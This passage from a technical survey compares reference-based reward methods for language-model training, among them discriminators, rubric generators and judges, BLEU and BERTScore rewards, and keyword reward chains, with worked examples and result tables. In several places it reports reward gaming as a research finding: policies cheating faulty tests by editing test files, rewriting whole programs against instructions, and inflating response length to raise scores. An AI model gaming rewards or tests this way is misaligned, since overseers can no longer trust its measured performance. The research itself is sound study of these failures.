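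The Countdown-Code scores are not accuracies, because a program that fails the test still earns 0.2 if it is readable. If all the programs were readable, scores of 0.449, 0.718 and 0.878 would mean that about 31%, 65% and 85% of the problems were solved.

On SMILES-to-formula, RAL clearly beat the verifier but lost to supervised fine-tuning by 13 points, 0.816 against 0.945. The fine-tuned model answers without reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter model can evidently learn to do that for formulas. A 0.6-billion-parameter model can't do it for four-digit products, which explains the fine-tuned model's score of 0.005 on that task. The references contain only the product, so the model has to learn on its own to multiply in stages. Reinforcement learning lets it do so, with or without a verifier.

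Bou and colleagues suggest why the judge beat the verifier on formulas. If all eight answers to a query are wrong, the verifier scores them all 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. The judge may still score C2H4O above C9H20 when the right formula is C2H6O. Its scores did tend to fall as the errors grew, and this tendency was stronger in larger judges. But the verifier's 0.679 is a weak baseline, since fine-tuning reached 0.945.

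Checking a product can be easier than computing it, which may explain how a judge can recognise a correct product in a single step when a model fine-tuned on the products can't produce one. The product of 1,234 and 5,678 must end in 2, because 4 × 8 = 32, and must be close to seven million. A judge that had learned a few such checks could reject many wrong products without doing the multiplication.

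Two details of the tests weaken the claim that the judge learned from references alone. The judge's prompt for Countdown-Code lists the rules for a valid solution, and its prompt for multiplication describes the references as exact products, so the judge did not have to infer from examples what the references had in common. Bou and colleagues also used a program to check the Countdown-Code references, which GPT-5.5 had written, and kept only the correct ones.

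They went on to use RAL for tasks with no verifier, such as writing abstracts for grant proposals.

### R-AIRL: expert reasoning and corrupted copies of it

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want the reward to cover the reasoning as well as the answer. Their method, R-AIRL, therefore needs references that include an expert's full reasoning. It also changes the two classes, because Fanconi and colleagues expect a plain split between expert and policy to teach the discriminator about style:

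- The good class contains the expert's reasoning and any reasoning by the policy that ends in the expert's answer.
- The bad class contains the policy's other attempts, together with copies of the expert's reasoning into which the researchers have put errors.

Each class now includes text in both styles, so style alone no longer separates the classes. R-AIRL also uses the references as an answer key, because it compares the policy's final answer with the expert's, as a simple verifier does. Fanconi and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as free of external verifiers.

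Response D shows a weakness of these labels. It ends in 93 °C, so it goes into the good class even though its reason is false. A corrupted copy of the reference that gave colder air as the cause would go into the bad class, so the discriminator would receive opposite labels for the same mistake.

The discriminator gives each token a probability D of belonging to the good class, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). A D of 0.75 gives a reward of 1.1, and a D of 0.999 gives 6.9. Damani and colleagues avoid this formula because it has no upper limit, so a few extreme scores can dominate an update. Training was less stable when every token was scored than when only the last one was. On the GSM8K school mathematics set, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with only the last token scored and 38.4% with every token scored. In some runs, the policy's reward rose but its accuracy did not.

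In seven of nine combinations of model and data set, R-AIRL with last-token scores beat supervised fine-tuning on the same reasoning. The gains were about 14 to 16 points on GSM8K but no more than two points on MMLU-Pro and on MedReason, a set of medical questions. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with R-AIRL than with fine-tuning on both MMLU-Pro and MedReason.

Per-token scores are more useful for locating mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With a Llama-3.1-8B reward model, the drop came within one token of the change 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The reward models were trained on reasoning with deliberately inserted errors, so they may be less accurate at locating naturally occurring mistakes.

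### VARL: multiplying by a verifier's verdict

Damani and colleagues keep the verifier and use the discriminator for what the verifier can't measure. Their method is called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), and its reward is

r(x, y) = 1[ y passes the verifier ] · D(x, y)

A wrong response gets no reward, however expert it looks, and a correct one gets more if it resembles the references. Adding the two terms would be riskier. If a program cheats its way past a faulty test and the discriminator correctly gives it a low score of D = 0.02, its reward is 0.02 with the product but 1.02 with the sum.

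For bug fixing, the references are 22,000 corrections that people made to short programs. A policy trained with the verifier alone learned to rewrite the programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to. Training with VARL raised the share of bugs fixed from 50% to 65%, similar to training with the verifier alone, and kept the edits about as small as the human ones.

For stories, a language model replaces the verifier and compares each story with a human-written one. The win rate rose from 2% to 22%. The discriminator reads a summary of each story's plot, style and tone. When it read the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories repeatedly rose and fell during training.

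Damani and colleagues also ran the discriminator without the verifier, a setup close to RAL. In bug fixing, the edits stayed small but accuracy did not improve. The win rate for stories rose only marginally, and there was no meaningful gain on Countdown-Code. They conclude that style is easier to learn from references than correctness. A discriminator can detect directly from the text that human edits are small, but it has to infer that they work.

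### Why the researchers disagree

Bou and colleagues argue that references are enough if the judge is capable and training runs long enough. Damani and colleagues found that the discriminator's score was a poor substitute for a verifier. Both groups used Countdown-Code, but with different set-ups.

| | RAL | VARL's discriminator without the verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | Qwen3-1.7B, already able to reason at length | Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on the references |
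| Discriminator | 1.7 to 32 billion parameters | Same starting model as the policy |
| What it reads | The expression, and whether the test file changed | Both files in full |
| References | All checked and correct | 10% cheat by changing the test file |
| Result | Matches a verifier with the largest judge | No meaningful gain in accuracy |

Judge size is the best-supported explanation, because Bou and colleagues varied it while keeping the policy and training settings fixed. Their 32-billion-parameter judge was 19 times the size of the Countdown-Code policy. They also tried VARL's product of judge and verifier with a judge the same size as the policy. The product scored 0.925 on multiplication and 0.854 on Countdown-Code, compared with 0.861 and 0.718 for the judge alone. The scores on formulas were almost the same. So with small judges, Bou and colleagues' results support Damani and colleagues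 on two of the three tasks.

Even so, RAL's smallest judge produced a policy that solved perhaps 65% of the Countdown-Code problems. Size can't be the whole explanation. The stronger starting policy, cleaner references and shorter judge input may all have contributed.

The kind of answer probably matters as well. A product or a formula has almost no style, and only one answer is right, so the policy can match the references only by being correct. In multiplication, the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy improved, as the formula for the ideal discriminator predicts. Corrected programs also differ in length, layout and variable names, and the discriminator can use these cues without determining whether a program works. Bou and colleagues expect such cues to become less useful once the policy has copied them, which would push the discriminator towards deeper differences.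 That could take a long time for programs, and it might never happen if the discriminator can't determine whether code works.

Training length is harder to compare because the papers define a step differently. RAL's 4,000 steps on Countdown-Code came to about two million responses, or about 17 passes through the training queries. RARO also needed more steps than training with a verifier to reach similar accuracy on Countdown, so stopping a run early can make references look less informative than they are. RARO's gap on DeepMath may have a different cause, since its critic is the same size as its policy and has to judge answers to problems that the policy often can't solve.

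Running the bug-fixing task with a much larger judge for several thousand steps would make the two groups' positions easier to compare. If accuracy still didn't rise, the limit would be what a judge can infer from the references rather than its size or the length of training.

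## How are references turned into rubrics for each query?

A discriminator has to infer what makes references good by comparing many of them with the policy's outputs. A rubric lists it directly for one query, as criteria that a judge can check one at a time and that differently worded responses can all meet. Suppose someone turns the boiling-water reference into four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
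| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives about 93 °C or the equivalent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Attributes the change to lower air pressure | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains how lower pressure lets water boil at a lower temperature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes no false claim about how altitude affects boiling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

Dividing by nine gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0.33, which GRPO turns into advantages of about 0.96 for A and B, −1.35 for C and −0.58 for D. With a rule that checked only the temperature, D's advantage was +0.58, so the rubric makes training discourage D instead of reinforcing it. But if the other three responses in the group were all like C, D would have the highest score and training would reinforce it, including its false reason.

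The reference, "about 93 °C, because air pressure is lower", supports only the first two criteria directly. Whoever writes the rubric has to add the other two.

### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write rubrics from reference answers for about 40,000 queries, half in medicine and half in science. The rubrics were meant to capture the facts and reasoning that an expert would consider essential, cover several aspects of quality, and include common errors. Each criterion was also meant to be one that a judge could check without specialist knowledge. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall.

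One medical query is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose) but recommends starting with about 150 mEq for safety. The rubric lists the formula and the 150 mEq dose as essential, and the reason for the smaller dose as important. A response that gave only the 780 mEq dose would fail an essential criterion, even though its arithmetic was correct.

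Other references contain much less. For a query about boric acid, the reference is a single sentence stating that it is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria comes directly from that sentence. OpenAI's o3-mini, which wrote the science rubrics, took the rest from the query and its own knowledge. One criterion requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a word in the query that is apparently a mistake for "emulsifiers". A rubric can therefore include a model's beliefs and errors from the query as well as an expert's knowledge.

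Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of combining the verdicts. In explicit aggregation, a judge marks each criterion as met (cⱼ = 1) or not (cⱼ = 0), and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the known one, this formula gives the same reward as a verifier. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric with its labels and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10.

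The explicit formula adds 0.9 when a response satisfies a pitfall criterion, so the criterion has to describe avoiding the fault. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes the fault itself. Taken literally, this criterion would reward a response for leaving out the risks.

### Do rubrics beat rating with the reference in view?

Gunjal and colleagues used both kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as a prompted judge. The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, the model trained with it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge that rated responses directly, without a rubric or reference. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain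 was 7%. The HealthBench result probably overstates the method's advantage, because HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing.

A separate experiment shows more clearly what the reference and the rubric each contribute. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench queries and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
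| --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating with the reference in view | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge the reference raised the score by 7.8 points over direct rating, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2, so much of the benefit doesn't require a rubric. Rubrics written without references beat rating with the reference by only 0.3 points, though the paper claims the difference is significant. One set-up scored 35.9% in this experiment, and what appears to be the same set-up scored 37.2% in another, so gaps of about a point probably mean little.

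That other experiment removed parts of the rubric. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Leaving out the pitfalls did not change the score, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. So a broader list of criteria seems to help, but there is no sign that the importance labels do. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make, which would explain why including the pitfalls didn't help.

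Rubrics can partly compensate for a weak judge. Across judges of different sizes, the trained policies scored 25.0% to 27.9% when the judge had a rubric and 22.0% to 25.4% when it did not. The rubric helped most with the smallest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Training one model to write rubrics and another to apply them

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the rubric writer and the judge are both general models with no special training for the task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, train a model for each job, so a new query needs no reference. They start from preference pairs, using the preferred response as the reference and the rejected one as an example of what to avoid.

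Most of the pairs come from public preference data. For science and medicine, Liu and colleagues sampled new responses from several models and had two existing reward models pick the best and worst. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote a rubric for each query in three steps:

1. List the query's explicit requirements, such as a word limit, as hard rules.
2. Note what makes the preferred response better than the rejected one.
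3. Rewrite each difference as a general principle, without any facts, names or numbers from the topic.

A language model then compared the two responses using the rubric. Liu and colleagues kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the preference label.

The third step removes much of what a reference can add, because the judge learns what to check but isn't given the facts. For a pair that ranks A over D, the rubric could include "explains the cause accurately" but not "attributes the change to lower air pressure". The judge would then need its own knowledge of physics to reject D's explanation that colder air is the cause.

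Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B to write the rubrics and another to apply them. The generator learns to reproduce each rubric from the query alone, with the loss

loss = −Σₜ log p( Rₜ | x, R₁ … Rₜ₋₁ )

where Rₜ is the rubric's t-th token. The judge has the same kind of loss on the text of the verdict, with the query, both responses and the rubric as input. Together the two models form Rubric-RM, which averaged 70.1% pairwise accuracy across ten sets of test questions. The best rival of similar size reached 61.7%. An untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics reached 57.7%.

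These comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from rubrics, because the competing models were built on different base models and the researchers did not train Qwen3-8B on the same pairs without rubrics. The best evidence for rubrics comes from an untrained judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Its average accuracy rose from 64.9% to 71.3% when it was given rubrics from GPT-4.1-mini. Nearly half of that gain came from one test of precise instruction following, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On ordinary chat, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. Rubrics may help most when the query contains explicit rules that a judge would otherwise overlook.

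Many of the criteria may also be unnecessary. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted a few criteria from each rubric in existing training data, and the accuracy of the resulting reward model changed by less than half a point. In their method, a large model first analyses each response, quoting evidence for its findings, then writes a short rubric from the differences. They trained a rubric generator on only 3,000 examples. With its rubrics, an untrained Qwen3-8B judge averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, and training the judge as well raised this to 87.0%.

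### Training the generator and judge by turns

Rubric-RM's generator learns to imitate another model's rubrics, and nothing in its loss depends on whether they help the judge. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, make helping the judge the goal. Their method, Rubric-ARM, starts with fine-tuning of the same kind, then trains both models to maximise

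E[ 1( o = o* ) ]

where o is the judge's verdict and o* is the preference label. No one labels the rubrics as good or bad. A rubric earns a reward of 1 if the judge reaches the right verdict with it, and 0 otherwise.

Training both models at once would be unstable, because each would be learning to work with a partner that kept changing. Rubric-ARM therefore alternates between two phases, both using GRPO:

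- **Judge:** the generator stays fixed and writes one rubric for each query. The judge earns a reward for the right verdict and another for addressing every criterion.
- **Generator:** the judge stays fixed. The generator writes several rubrics for each query and learns to favour those that lead the judge to the right verdict.

Each round trains the judge first. Xu and colleagues argue that the generator's updates are noisier early in training, so it should learn from a judge that is already fairly reliable. Their proof relies on an assumption about the relative size of the two models' gradients, but the experiments also support this order. On the ten test sets used for Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%. Training the generator first reduced the average to 72.4%, while removing the reward for addressing every criterion reduced it to 72.6%. Rubric-RM had scored 70.1%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash,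 a general model with no training for the task, scored 78.5%.

Rubric-ARM also worked better as a reward than RM-R1, a judge that reasons at length without a rubric generator trained this way. Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rubric-ARM's judge compared each sampled response with the policy's most likely response, in both orders. A response earned 1 for winning both comparisons, 0.5 for winning one and 0 for winning neither. The policy's average on tests of chat and instruction following rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 for a policy trained with RM-R1.

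One weakness of the objective is that a bad rubric can still lead to the right verdict. If the pair is A and C, a rubric whose only criterion is brevity favours A, the shorter response, and earns the full reward without mentioning boiling. The generator is given only the query, so it can't choose a criterion to suit the two responses. But if shorter responses tended to win across the training data, it could learn to include brevity in every rubric.

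### Teaching the judge to reject a misleading rubric

A judge that follows every rubric can be less accurate than one that uses no rubrics. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) measured this on 300 difficult pairs in which the rejected response has the more appealing style. Two base models wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5 rated the rubrics' quality. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of judges trained from the same two models.

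| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated high-quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated low-quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Both judges scored more than ten points lower with low-quality rubrics. The rating method accounts for part of this difference, because GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one.

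C2 uses the judge's own reactions to find good and bad rubrics. For each preference pair, a base model writes 16 rubrics. The same model then judges the pair with and without each one, which gives a margin:

m = log p(preferred response) − log p(rejected response)

A rubric counts as helpful if it makes the margin positive and larger than it was without a rubric, and as misleading if it makes the margin negative and smaller than it was. Suppose a pair ranks B over D, and the margin without a rubric is 0.5. A rubric that requires the correct cause might raise the margin to 1.5, which would make it helpful. One that requires a temperature in degrees Celsius penalises B for using Fahrenheit, and is misleading if it lowers the margin to −0.4. A rubric that lowers the margin to 0.2 is neither.

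C2 keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. It trains the generator on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. It trains the judge with GRPO, which rewards the judge for choosing the right response, correctly labelling the rubric as helpful or misleading, and following the required format. In use, if the judge labels a rubric as misleading, the system discards it and has the judge compare the responses again without it.

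Kawabata and Sugawara trained C2 and a judge without rubrics on the same 5,000 preference pairs, a comparison missing from the OpenRubrics experiments. Averaged over four benchmarks, C2 scored 78.5% with Qwen3-8B, and the judge without rubrics scored 74.7%. With Tulu3-8B, the scores were 58.3% and 55.0%. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens, but on one benchmark it stayed roughly two points ahead when the other judge was given the same amount of compute and took a majority vote.

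According to the paper's abstract, C2 lets an 8-billion-parameter model match a judge that receives rubrics from a model four times larger. This is true for Qwen3-8B, which scored 78.4% with the larger model's rubrics. But Tulu3-8B scored 70.4% with them, 12 points more than with C2, so a weak model still gains a great deal from better rubrics.

The ability to reject rubrics helps most when many of them are bad. As the share of low-quality rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of the Qwen3-8B judge without this ability fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. In a separate test, replacing C2's judge with one that couldn't assess rubrics lowered performance by 2.3 points, and leaving the generator untrained lowered it by 1.5.

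The generators in C2 and CDRRM read both responses before writing a rubric, so each new pair needs its own rubric. Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM write rubrics from the query alone and can reuse one rubric for every response to that query, which takes less compute in reinforcement learning.

Scores are hard to compare across these papers, even when the starting model is the same. On the RM-Bench test, the C2 paper reports 80.1% for an untrained Qwen3-8B and 87.8% for C2. The CDRRM paper reports 86.1% for its method with an untrained judge and 62.2% for Rubric-RM. Training on rubrics is unlikely to have made Qwen3-8B 18 points worse. Rubric-RM runs with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off, which may explain part of the difference.

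### Keeping the criteria useful as the policy improves

A criterion stops being useful once every response meets it, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and the criterion then has no effect on the advantages. If the policy learned to give 93 °C and lower air pressure every time, and never made a false claim, only the one-point criterion about the mechanism would separate its responses. Two responses that met it would score 1 and two that didn't would score 0.89. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of +1 and −1, so a minor criterion would determine the whole update.

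A rubric can also give full marks to responses that differ in important ways. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a query about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric requires only a mention of limewater turning milky. One response usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility, yet both get full marks.

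OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training. At each step, it pairs responses from the current policy with responses from either the initial policy or the policy from the previous step. A prompted language model, o3-mini, turns differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria. Eight comparisons add about eight criteria per query after duplicates are removed.

Criteria can also carry negative weights, because the reward divides the points earned by the sum of the positive weights only. If the last criterion in the boiling-water rubric became "makes a false claim about how altitude affects boiling", worth −2, the positive weights would sum to 7. D would then score (3 − 2)/7, or 0.14, and C would score −2/7, or −0.29.

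Rezaei and colleagues also give a formal reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and the rubric contains only some of them. With g for the direction in which training moves the policy,

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √( E‖∇ log π‖² ) · Σ |weights of the missing criteria|

Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit on how far training can go in the wrong direction. The result assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there. A false or irrelevant criterion could increase the error.

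To test the method, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general queries with human-written rubrics, which average about ten criteria each. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks. The third column adjusts for judges' tendency to prefer longer responses.

| Reward in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (initial policy) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
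| Direct rating by a judge | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| With added criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| With added criteria from pairs (OnlineRubrics, previous step) | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Criteria from pairs of responses worked better than criteria from single responses, so the benefit does not come only from having more criteria. But adjusting for length shrinks OnlineRubrics' lead over the human-written rubric on AlpacaEval from 8.6 points to 2.4. It also removes the human-written rubric's entire 16-point gain, so the policy trained with that rubric may have satisfied more criteria mainly by writing longer responses. When the researchers trained on expert science and mathematics queries instead, OnlineRubrics scored 38.1% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 36.2% for the human-written rubrics alone.

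*Chasing the Tail* (2025) also revises rubrics repeatedly. According to the OpenRubrics paper, it does so to limit over-optimisation, where a policy's score keeps rising after its responses stop improving.

Adding criteria also reduces the influence of the original experts. For a general query, o3-mini adds about eight criteria to the original ten, so it writes more than 40% of the rubric. It also selects on its own which differences to reward. OpenRubrics and C2 test their rubrics against preference labels, but OnlineRubrics does not test its new criteria this way.

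A sound criterion is useful only if the judge can tell whether a response meets it. Rezaei and colleagues compared several language models' verdicts on individual criteria with human verdicts, measuring agreement by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a criterion people marked as met than to one they marked as unmet. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models averaged 0.81 on general queries and 0.77 on expert ones, so splitting a reference into separate criteria narrows each check but does not make it reliable.

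## How much does a trained reward model gain over simpler uses of the same references?

A developer with a reference for every query can use the references without training a reward model or writing rubrics. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to reproduce the references. The developer can also reward responses for resembling the reference, show the reference to a prompted judge, or measure the probability the policy assigns to it. All of these methods take fewer resources than training a reward model. How much worse they perform depends on the task and the size of the models.

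### Counting shared words

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a response shares with a reference:

BLEU = BP · exp( ¼ Σₙ log pₙ ), for n from 1 to 4

Here pₙ is the share of the response's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with each distinct sequence counted at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the response is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the response.

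The table applies this to the boiling-water responses, with "about 93 °C, because air pressure is lower" as the reference. The calculation ignores capitals and punctuation. It also adds 1 to both the number of matches and the total for each sequence length, because otherwise a single length with no matches would make the score zero.

| Response | Shared words | Shared two-word sequences | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
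| A (right) | 7 of 21 | 5 of 20 | 0.22 |
| B (right) | 0 of 26 | 0 of 25 | 0.039 |
| C (wrong) | 2 of 29 | 0 of 28 | 0.046 |
| D (right number, false reason) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 9 | 0.38 |

C scores higher than B only because it contains "°C" and "is". D scores highest because it is short and starts with the same words as the reference. With these scores, GRPO would reinforce D most strongly and discourage B slightly more than C.

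Even so, BLEU scores often match people's preferences. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 889 queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two responses. With five references per query, all written by language models, the response users chose had the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time. Two trained reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, matched users' choices 76.7% and 77.6% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one. Always picking the longer response matched users' choices 65.1% of the time.

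One example query asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The preferred response had the same figure, 6.1 billion, and the same language headings as the reference, and the other response had neither. Pairs like this are easier to separate than B and C. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look very different.

Agreement also depends on which model wrote the reference. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than 72% agreement, while one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, less than always picking the longer response. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the responses and most of their word sequences had no match in them.

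### Training on word overlap

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They started from 50,000 queries, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the initial policy's responses had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote about 45% of the references for the original 50,000 queries, and language models wrote the rest. The table gives average scores on four tests of instruction following, all judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

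| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with the reward model scored 1.3 and 2.4 points higher than training with BLEU for the Qwen policies, and 0.6 points lower for Llama. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-7B by only one point and made Qwen2.5-3B worse, so the gains with BLEU came from the references. Supervised fine-tuning did best on Llama, which had already been fine-tuned on the full pool because it was otherwise too weak for GRPO.

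Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which policy had written each one. They rated the BLEU policy's response at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so they can't show that the two policies are equal. The training queries also suited BLEU, since the researchers chose mostly writing tasks after finding that BLEU agreed best with reward models on writing and code.

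### Comparing meanings

BERTScore uses vectors from a language model to compare words by meaning, so "atmosphere" can partly match "air". Zhao and colleagues use its recall as the reward in their method, RefAlign. With v for the vectors of the response's tokens and u for those of the reference's m tokens,

recall = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ vᵢ · uⱼ

The measure matches each reference token to the most similar token in the response, then averages the similarities. This should narrow B's disadvantage, but it doesn't check facts. "Colder" might match "lower" quite well, even though the difference between them is D's mistake.

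Recall also favours long responses, because they contain more tokens that could match the reference. Zhao and colleagues counter this by multiplying the score by 1 + 1/(40 + length), but this factor only falls from 1.01 for a response of 60 tokens to 1.002 for one of 460. After training, the average response on AlpacaEval was 57% longer with Mistral-7B and 23% longer with Llama-3-8B.

RefAlign beat supervised fine-tuning on the same references. Mistral-7B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score was 31.5 with RefAlign and 21.0 with fine-tuning, and Llama-3-8B's scores were 38.9 and 32.5. The researchers also compared BERTScore with a trained reward model for labelling preference pairs for SimPO, a method similar to DPO. Mistral-7B scored 35.9 with BERTScore's labels and 32.1 with the trained model's, but Llama-3-8B scored only 39.3 with BERTScore's labels and 44.7 with the trained model's. The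 figures for the trained model come from an earlier paper, so other differences between the experiments may have affected the gaps.

A safety test gives a closer comparison, because the references come from the same research project as the reward models used to train the competing model, Beaver. Beaver was trained over three rounds with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm, both trained on human preferences. On 83 inappropriate questions, GPT-4o compared the harmlessness of each policy's responses with that of the final Beaver model's responses.

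| Policy | Won | Tied | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beaver after one round | 17 | 18 | 48 |
| RefAlign, preferred responses as references | 12 | 9 | 62 |
| RefAlign, references by Llama-3.3-70B | 40 | 19 | 24 |

RefAlign did much worse than the final Beaver model when it used the project's own preferred responses as references. A variant that calculated the advantages differently won 17 comparisons, as many as Beaver after one round. RefAlign did better than Beaver only with references from a stronger language model, which Beaver's training did not use. The quality of the references therefore mattered more here than whether a reward model was trained.

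### A chain of checkable rewards

Most of the words that BLEU counts are unimportant. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the words that convey the content. Before training, a language model lists the key points a response must cover and picks short keywords for each from the reference. These keywords make up about 15% of the reference's text.

During training, a program finds the keywords in the response. For each key point, it takes the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, then divides its length by the number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more. The content reward is the average over the key points.

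Suppose the boiling-water reference has two key points, the temperature (keyword "93 °C") and the cause (keywords "air pressure" and "lower"). A scores 1 for the temperature. It scores 2/3 for the cause because it has both keywords in order but uses "lower" twice. Its average is 0.83. D scores 1 and 0, an average of 0.5, so A now ranks above D, which corrects BLEU's ranking. B contains none of the keywords and still scores 0, the same as C. The method reduces this problem by using three references and taking the best match for each key point, so a reference that gave the temperature as 200 °F would give B some credit.

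When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the share of keywords present instead of dividing by the larger count, the policy wrote very long responses to include more keywords. Its average score on five tests was 17.8, compared with 31.1 for the full method.

The other half of the reward covers style. The language model writes short Python programs that check features such as length and formatting, and gives each a weight. Without this half, the average fell to 28.3.

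The table compares the method with others on two Qwen2.5 policies. Except where noted, each used 10,000 queries. IFEval is one of the five tests in the average, and a program scores it by checking whether responses follow explicit instructions.

| Training | 3B, average | 7B, average | 3B, IFEval | 7B, IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 22.0 | 24.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.7 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 42.3 |
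| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 queries | 30.5 | 38.5 | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 29.2 | 39.5 |
| Policy's probability of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 | 32.6 | 42.6 |
| Prompted judge with a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 | 35.4 | 43.9 |
| Trained 8B reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 32.8 | 43.2 |
| Reward chain | 31.1 | 39.8 | 37.7 | 47.8 |

The reward chain beat the trained reward model by about 2.5 points on average and by nearly five on IFEval, where a language model's preferences don't affect the score. The trained reward model beat fine-tuning by only one to two points, and fine-tuning on ten times as many references did better than it did. A developer who can get more references cheaply might do better to fine-tune on them than to add a general reward model.

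BLEU did worse than fine-tuning in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but better in Chang and colleagues', which used the same two Qwen models. The training queries may explain the difference. Chang and colleagues selected writing-heavy queries on which the policy's BLEU score was low, while Jiang and colleagues sampled theirs at random from a general set. So BLEU may not come as close to a reward model on other data.

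Simpler rewards also save only a little computing time, because most of the time goes to generating responses. Chang and colleagues report that BLEU scores responses up to 48 times faster than their reward model, but in Jiang and colleagues' runs, a training step took 122 seconds with BLEU or the reward chain and 132 seconds with the trained reward model.

### Showing the reference to a prompted judge

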